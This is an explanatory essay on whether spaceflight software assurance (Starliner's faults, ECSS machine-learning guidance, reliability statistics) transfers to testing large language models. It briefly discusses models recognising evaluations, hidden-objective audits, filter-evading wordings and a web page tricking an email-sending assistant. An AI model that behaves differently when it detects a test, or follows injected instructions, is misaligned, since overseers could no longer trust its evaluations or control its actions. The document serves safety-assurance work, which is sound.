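Starliner set its mission clock from the rocket's clock about 11 hours before launch. It was supposed to wait until the final countdown, when the rocket's clock would be correct. When the engine firing was due, the mission clock therefore read roughly 11.5 hours, and the software treated the firing time as already past.

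Controllers sent commands for a manual firing, but radio interference kept some of them from reaching the capsule in time. The engines began firing while the capsule was still holding its solar panels towards the Sun, so it wasn't pointing in the best direction. The capsule reached a safe orbit but used too much fuel to continue to the space station.

According to GeekWire, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, told journalists that the company had tested extensively but had never simulated the mission in one run from launch to docking, which could have taken more than 25 hours. Engineers had instead tested it in separate "chunks". A chunk that begins after launch needs a starting time, and if testers supply the right one, the test can't reveal that the capsule would have got it wrong. Mulholland acknowledged that a complete run might have exposed the fault.

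### The second fault and its correction in orbit

The clock error prompted Boeing and NASA to look for other code that could endanger the mission, and they found some in the return sequence. Before re-entry, the crew module separates from the service module, which carries most of the thrusters and is then discarded. While the two are attached, computers in the crew module control each thruster. After separation, controllers in the service module take over and need a different map of which valve belongs to which thruster, but the software used the same map in both situations.

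Boeing managers said that firing the wrong thrusters could have pushed the service module back into the crew module, making the crew module tumble or damaging the heat shield that protects it during re-entry (Weitering, 2020, *Boeing's 2nd Starliner software glitch could have led to an in-space collision*).

The team rewrote the code and verified it again in Boeing's laboratories. According to Spaceflight Now's *Safety panel concerned about quality control on Boeing crew capsule*, mission control uploaded the correction shortly before re-entry. The modules separated safely, and the capsule landed in New Mexico on December 22.

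The flight lasted about two days, so the team had far less time than a software change normally gets. Haste was reasonable because the team knew that the existing code was wrong and the capsule had to come down. Reverting to the old version would have brought back the fault. But the successful landing is weak evidence for Boeing's usual methods, since the team found the error only through a search prompted by the first failure. A speaker quoted by The Space Review doubted that anyone would have found it otherwise.

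Testing the separation firing on a sufficiently accurate copy of the service module's controller should have revealed the problem before launch. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), which also reported the investigators' first findings about Starliner, said that both faults were detectable but got past multiple safeguards. Either could have destroyed the capsule if people on the ground had not intervened.

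### What Boeing and NASA changed

A joint review team had listed 61 corrective actions for the two software faults by March 2020. Its final total, which also covered the radio problem, was 80 recommendations. AmericaSpace's *NASA provides update on CST-100 Starliner anomaly forward path* (2020) gives the breakdown:

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Change boards, peer reviews and use of experts | 35 |
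| Testing and simulation | 21 |
| Requirements with several logical conditions | 10 |
| Corrections to the code | 7 |
| Organisation and safety culture | 7 |

Fewer than one in ten concerned the code itself. This fits the view of Doug Loverro, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, that the two faults were symptoms of a development process that had let errors through at many points. Boeing promised to simulate the full outward and return journeys before every flight, and to check its code whenever the hardware design changed.

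NASA had also missed the faults, and it said it would place staff with Boeing's software team, carry out more audits, recheck the evidence that software controlled each hazard, and improve its own independent verification and validation (IV&V). The last promise suggests that independent reviewers can miss the same faults as developers, especially if nobody has run the test that would expose them.

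In October 2020, NASA's safety advisory panel recommended that the agency build a way to test all the flight computers for its Artemis Moon missions together, from end to end, according to NASASpaceflight's *ASAP urges NASA to build cross-program computer test capability for Artemis* (2020).

Before Starliner's second test flight, Boeing and NASA rehearsed the mission in a five-day simulation after weeks of dry runs, according to SciTechDaily. AIAA's *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (2021) reports that they had closed every action from the review by June 2021. The review's 80 recommendations dealt mainly with software and how Boeing and NASA managed it, so closing them did not show that the rest of the capsule had enough margin. An investigation into Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, found hardware failures, cultural problems and "qualification gaps",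 according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

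## Whether spaceflight's standards transfer to AI

Brundage and colleagues argue that the AI industry should quickly adopt best practices from more mature industries. They point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all get more rigorous outside checks than AI systems do. Spaceflight looks like a promising source of such practices because some of its failures resemble those of AI companies. Boeing tested Starliner's mission in separate pieces and missed a fault that a complete run might have exposed. Anthropic's tests in 2025 missed faults on some of the routes that customers' requests took.

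Engineers who apply these standards to space software are more cautious. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) explains that existing European software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, but engineers can't use them to verify machine learning for critical uses.

Both views can be right, because spaceflight's standards are a collection of practices that rest on different assumptions. This is how eight of them fit a large language model:

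| Practice | What it assumes | Does a language model fit? | What to add or use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance against a qualified version | The delivered item matches the tested one | Yes for the weights, not always for the service | Tests through the customers' own route |
| Configuration control | Every change passes through one record | Yes | A baseline that includes prompts, filters and routing |
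| Independent checkers | Outsiders can see the work and report bad news | Yes, if the contract allows it | Review of data and tests as well as code |
| Anomaly reporting | Staff can recognise and reproduce a fault | Partly | Full logs and many repeat attempts |
| Retest after change | Engineers know what a change can affect | Rarely | The whole test suite after a change to weights or prompt |
| Requirement tracing | Each function has a requirement and a place in the design | Only from requirement to test | Searches for behaviour nobody asked for |
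| Code coverage | Untested behaviour lies in code that hasn't run | No | Coverage of uses and attacks |
| Defined operating environment | Engineers know the conditions in advance | Only for narrow products | Limits on use, and a watch for new uses |

### Knowing which version is running

A company can check a model's weights more easily than a space agency can check a pump, because every copy should be identical and a hash can confirm it. But that check would have missed Anthropic's serving faults, because the hash would have matched throughout. ECSS recommends that engineers who compress a trained model, for example by quantization, repeat the earlier evaluations and then test the model again on the hardware that will run it. An AI company could similarly send a fixed set of questions through the same servers and filters as its customers' requests. It couldn't expect identical answers, but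 it could use the statistical tests that outsiders use to compare two endpoints.

Configuration control needs little adaptation, since prompts, filters and routing rules are ordinary files and settings. The main difficulty is pace, because a mission team may spend months on a new flight plan, while a chatbot company might change several components in a day. Software can record all these changes automatically, but people have to decide which need review. The record also has to cover every way of making a change, or someone can get around it, as happened with Grok's system prompt in May 2025.

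### Retests, anomalies and independent checkers

In conventional software, an engineer can often read the code to find which functions use a changed value, then retest those. Nobody can do this reliably with a language model. Even Anthropic's short instruction about the length of Claude Code's replies lowered an evaluation score. A company therefore has to rerun its whole test suite after changing the weights or the prompt. This is easier than it would be for a spacecraft, because an AI company can run thousands of test conversations at once, whereas a complete simulation of one Starliner flight could take more than a day.

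*Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations* (Anderson and Simske, 2025) recommends testing every update, logging it securely and archiving the previous version in case the team has to restore it. It also recommends more simulations whenever controllers encounter an untested combination of conditions. The second practice would suit AI companies, because a new kind of use can make old tests inadequate even when the system hasn't changed.

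Anomaly reporting is harder to transfer because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears in one of every 200 attempts, an engineer who tries 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing. The engineer would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. An AI company shouldn't close a report just because a few attempts failed to reproduce it. It also can't open a separate investigation for every bad answer when it has hundreds of millions of users, so it has to group similar reports first.

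Independent checking depends mostly on contracts and budgets, and the same arrangements could work for AI. Assessors who can interview only the employees OpenAI selects or approves have limited managerial independence by NASA's definition.

The reviewers' work would have to change, however. *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025), a presentation from the spacecraft maker Thales Alenia Space, concludes that traditional independent verification "does not fully transfer". Reviewers can still check requirements, but reading code reveals little about what a model has learned. Petrucci recommends that they check the training data for bias and gaps, test the model with hostile inputs and simulate radiation damage. For the most critical software, he also calls for formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring.

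### Why tracing and code coverage mostly fail

A company can trace a requirement, such as refusing to help with nerve agents, forwards to the tests that check it. Tracing part of a model back to a requirement is much harder. An engineer looking at Ariane 5's alignment code could have asked which requirement made it run after lift-off. A language model has no separate section of weights for each function, so an engineer usually can't pick out one part and ask the same question.

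The ECSS handbook warns that a model adapted from an earlier one may keep functions unrelated to its new job, a danger similar to that of reusing Ariane 4's software. Among other remedies, the handbook suggests not adapting old models at all, but companies make chatbots by fine-tuning a pre-trained model, so they can't follow that advice without changing how they build their products. They can instead search for unwanted behaviour through open-ended audits or by comparing two versions' activations.

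Code coverage is even less informative. A language model performs much the same series of calculations whatever the question, so a few prompts could exercise nearly all of its code while revealing almost nothing about its answers to other prompts. Some researchers measure neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's units a set of tests activates. ECSS reports that DeepEvolution, a tool based on this idea, was better than another tool at finding inputs on which a model and its quantized version gave different outputs. Finding such inputs could help with acceptance, but activating a unit doesn't show that the model's answer was right.

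For some small networks, engineers can prove mathematically that every input in a given range will keep the output within safe limits. ECSS cautions that this becomes difficult for any non-trivial model, and that some proofs take more computing power than training did.

A more practical measure for a chatbot is the share of situations likely to arise in use that have been tested. Twenty subjects, ten languages, five kinds of user and eight styles of attack make 8,000 combinations. Thirty tests of each would require 240,000 conversations. Even if the model passed them all, 30 tests would be too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% in any one combination. The company would have to concentrate on the most dangerous combinations, much as NASA's independent reviewers do.

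Traditional coverage still works for the ordinary code around the model. The bug that kept deleting Claude Code's earlier reasoning was in that code, but meeting a coverage target would have exposed it only if someone had also checked the turns after the first deletion.

### An environment that nobody can fully describe

Ariane 5's engineers knew the rocket's planned trajectory but left it out of the guidance unit's specification. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent information to include, because people will use the chatbot in ways the developer didn't foresee.

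For machine learning on spacecraft, ECSS suggests a distribution check. Software compares each new input with data the model has already received, and if the input is too different, a simpler and more dependable program takes over. The check makes sense for a camera or a pressure sensor, but unusual wording is a poor warning sign for a language model. Most long questions are new and the model answers many of them well, while a dangerous request can look ordinary.

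A narrower product comes closer to meeting the assumption. A hospital could limit an assistant to questions about the hospital's procedures and test those uses thoroughly. A company with a general chatbot can group conversations by subject, as Anthropic does with Clio, and write new tests when an unfamiliar use becomes common. But those tests come after people have started relying on the answers, whereas rocket engineers can simulate the trajectory before launch.

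### How much failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a system has the same probability of failure, p, in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that reduces this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). This gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

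A typical aviation safety target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one unit.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that a single unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With ten units running at once, the first failure would come after about 114,000 years, and they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

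Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and predict the final program's reliability from the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trends for this program and five others to the required reliability. Finding the last bug would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

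In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

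### Three million conversations

One great advantage a chatbot company has here is the number of trials it can collect. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation per million, it needs about 3 million conversations without that failure. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had only one conversation a week, ChatGPT would reach 3 million in about an hour. A hospital assistant with 2,000 conversations a day would need more than four years.

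Those conversations have to come from a random sample of real use. Three million staff-written test questions would measure only how often the chatbot fails on the questions staff write. The sample also has to represent the use that the company's claim covers, so conversations with programmers can't show how safely the chatbot advises nurses.

Somebody also has to recognise the failures. Butler and Finelli point out that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per conversation, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to check 3 million conversations. An AI grader would be much faster, but if it caught only half the failures, the company would need 6 million conversations with no detected failures to support the same claim.

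The count starts again after any change that may affect the failure rate. If the hospital's supplier rewrites the prompt every month, the hospital will collect only about 60,000 conversations between changes, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 20,000. It can combine results from several versions only if it has good evidence that the changes didn't affect this kind of failure.

The same statistical limit applies to flight software. Engineers make up for it partly by examining the design, tracing its requirements and testing its logic. Those methods provide much less evidence about a language model, so an AI company has to rely more on trials. It can get many trials after release, but by then a failure can harm a user.

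### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule applies when failures occur by chance, but an attacker looks for them deliberately. Suppose a certain wording gets past a chatbot's filter, and ordinary users write something like it in only one of every ten million conversations. A random sample of 3 million conversations has about a 74% chance of including no examples. If an attacker finds that wording and posts it online, thousands of people could use it the same day, and it might work nearly every time.

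Conditions such as vibration, heat and radiation dominate a spacecraft's design, and they occur regardless of its weak points, although space agencies also have to protect their computers from hackers. People attacking an AI system search for its weak points, so the effort they need to succeed is a more useful measure than the average failure rate. A company could report that skilled testers needed 200 hours to find a working attack on the old filter and 500 hours on the new one. The hours depend on who the testers are and what help they have, and a published attack can reduce the effort to almost nothing.

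Evaluation awareness is a problem that spacecraft engineers don't have, because a valve can't recognise a test. Engineers judge a spacecraft simulator by how accurately it reproduces flight conditions. A test of an AI model may also have to be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it. Otherwise, even millions of successful trials would not establish how the model behaves with real users. This is a strong reason to include samples of real traffic, replayed past conversations and, where possible, examinations of the model's activations.

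### NIST's argument for continuous updates

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to the announcement, the proof shows that no fixed, finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, which supports moving AI security away from a "one and done" approach. The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a system built on a finite set of rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

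Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a preprint, starts by assuming unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. It treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The argument then proceeds in four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words.
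2. For any number n, only finitely many computer programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is true that every program that prints the prompt is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose the checker could prove this for one of those prompts. A program could then search through all the prompts and proofs until it found that case, and print the prompt.
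4. The search program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n. If the code takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. It would have printed a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer could print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement.

The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of that program. For example, a filter that rejected everything would stop every attack, though it would make the chatbot useless. To reach Vassilev's conclusion, a proof would have to connect the unprovable statement to the filter's decision and require the system to answer legitimate questions.

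A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement that the checker can't prove is false, so that case doesn't supply the unprovable truth needed to prove the theorem. The length limit also makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of forbidden prompts could exist, although nobody could write or test it in practice.

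Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed arguments of this general kind in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They concluded that some rule out a 100% guarantee of security, but that others are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use.

Vassilev's practical advice is still sound, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. He cites research by Zou and colleagues in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. He also notes that a historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break banks' encryption. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails when testers find one, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

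Checking deployed AI systems between releases resembles spaceflight, where controllers monitor a spacecraft after launch, correct its software and prepare for faults they can't prevent. However, frequent updates to an AI system make it harder to accumulate statistical evidence. A company that changes its filter every week may have to restart its count of failure-free conversations each time. It can reduce this problem by separately measuring failures that the filter couldn't have affected.

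### Safety cages

The European handbook's main safeguard against uncertainty about machine learning is a safety cage, a set of conventional programs or devices that limit what a model's output can do. In one example, a model uses camera images to estimate a spacecraft's distance from another craft it is approaching. A conventional algorithm called a Kalman filter calculates a plausible range for the distance. If the model's estimate falls outside that range, the software raises an alarm, and the spacecraft can switch to other sensors or move away.

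The handbook covers most levels of critical software but excludes the highest, where a failure could cause a catastrophe that nothing else would prevent. A model can still contribute to a function whose failure could be catastrophic if a safeguard compensates for the model's failures. If that safeguard is software, it has to meet the standard for the highest level. This software safeguard, or cage, therefore lets engineers apply the strictest rules to a program they can read and trace.

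ECSS also advises "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because two models may fail for the same reason. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running several separately written versions of a program, because experiments couldn't show that the versions would fail independently enough. Suppose a chatbot and its classifier each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous request in a million will get past both. If the classifier also misses half of the requests that the chatbot misses, one in 2,000 will.

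AI companies often ignore this advice, and for text they have little choice. Conventional code can check whether a distance is between 40 and 60 metres, but it can't reliably judge whether a paragraph gives dangerous medical advice. Conventional code can control actions more easily. The company behind the invented assistant could use an ordinary program that sends emails only to addresses the user has approved. This restriction would hold even if a web page had tricked the model, as long as the model couldn't alter the program or the list of addresses. It wouldn't stop the model from writing something harmful to an approved address.

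The handbook gives advice and doesn't set requirements. ECSS's (2025) chart of European space standards marks a machine learning standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, as new. ESA describes a project that applies verification methods to spacecraft telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation, none of which involves a general chatbot. The handbook acknowledges in its conclusion that it will probably need updates for advances such as generative AI, which grew enormously while it was being written.

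### Aviation standards and proxy systems

Aviation regulators are also adapting their rules instead of replacing them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are working on guidance for checking models and their training data, and for monitoring the models in service. According to the article, manufacturers will probably begin with narrow uses that engineers can verify thoroughly. EASA's scheme, as ECSS describes it, separates AI that assists a person, AI that works alongside a person and AI that acts with greater autonomy.

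SAE and EUROCAE, two organisations that write industry standards for aviation, set up a joint group on AI in 2019. It has more than 500 members and began by listing the problems that machine learning creates for existing certification methods. The European space handbook says the group planned to publish a certification standard in 2023, a date that had passed when the handbook came out.

When a situation would be too dangerous or expensive to create for a test, NIST researchers Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) suggest testing a safer system that resembles the critical one instead. In *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, they propose that engineers assess the critical system's risks, find possible substitutes, test how similar they are to it, and then write and run tests of misuse. For a self-driving car, the paper proposes robots that vacuum floors, kill weeds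 or mow lawns, which use similar methods to navigate and avoid obstacles.

The paper acknowledges that a proxy probably won't cover everything and that matching the training data may be impossible. Its example also shows how difficult it is to measure similarity. The vacuum cleaner gets a 9 for risk to people, the highest score and the same as the car.

A smaller model with similar training, the obvious proxy for a large language model, may be unreliable. In the hidden-objective experiments, two methods that had exposed the objective in Anthropic's original model failed when researchers repeated the training on a Llama model. AI companies also have less need for a proxy, because they can copy the model exactly and test the copy in a safe environment, such as one with a fake email server that delivers nothing. What the test can show is then limited by how closely that environment matches the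 real one.

### Running a new version in parallel

Anderson and Simske recommend first running a new AI system on a spacecraft without letting it control anything. The system receives the same information as the crew or the existing software, and engineers compare its decisions with those of the crew or software. It could begin on an uncrewed cargo vehicle, then take on low-risk tasks such as scheduling, and get more authority only after the astronauts trust it. ECSS recommends the same method for updates and calls it shadow deployment.

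This transfers well to a chatbot's first reply. The company sends a user's message to both versions, shows the user only the old version's answer and grades both. If it did this with 1% of the traffic in the earlier ChatGPT example, it would collect 3 million comparisons in about four days without showing anyone the new version's answers. OpenAI's method of re-running old conversations is similar, but a live comparison also uses the current servers and that day's questions.

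Replaying a recorded conversation with a new version becomes less realistic as the conversation continues, because the user is responding to answers the new version didn't write. Agents are harder to replay. If the old version edited a file that the new one would have deleted, their situations differ from then on, and engineers have to simulate what the new version would have encountered next.

Parallel running also needs evaluation criteria, or nobody will count a flattering answer as a failure.

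### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single method is enough, so a company can set out evidence from several in a safety case. Petrucci's method for aerospace software builds a safety case from modules, each with a stated level of confidence. AI companies are starting to use safety cases too, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes access to them.

Suppose the invented company claims that its assistant will send an unwanted email in fewer than one session per 100,000. The company could support this with several kinds of evidence:

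| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can write only to approved addresses | Review and coverage tests of the program that sends email | Another tool that can also send messages |
| It rarely sends an email the user didn't request | 300,000 sampled sessions with no failures | A new model or prompt, or a grader that misses failures |
| Attackers can't easily make it do so | Attempts by skilled outside testers | A newly published attack |
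| The company will notice failures | Planted examples that the monitor detected | Sessions that bypass the monitor |

This makes the gaps easier to find than a list of test scores would, and shows which parts to re-examine after a change. For example, a new prompt would affect the second and third rows but probably not the first.

A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. Ariane 5's engineers had an argument for leaving three variables unprotected. To prevent the failure, a reviewer would have had to ask whether anyone had checked that argument against the rocket's trajectory, and would have needed the authority to delay the launch until someone did.
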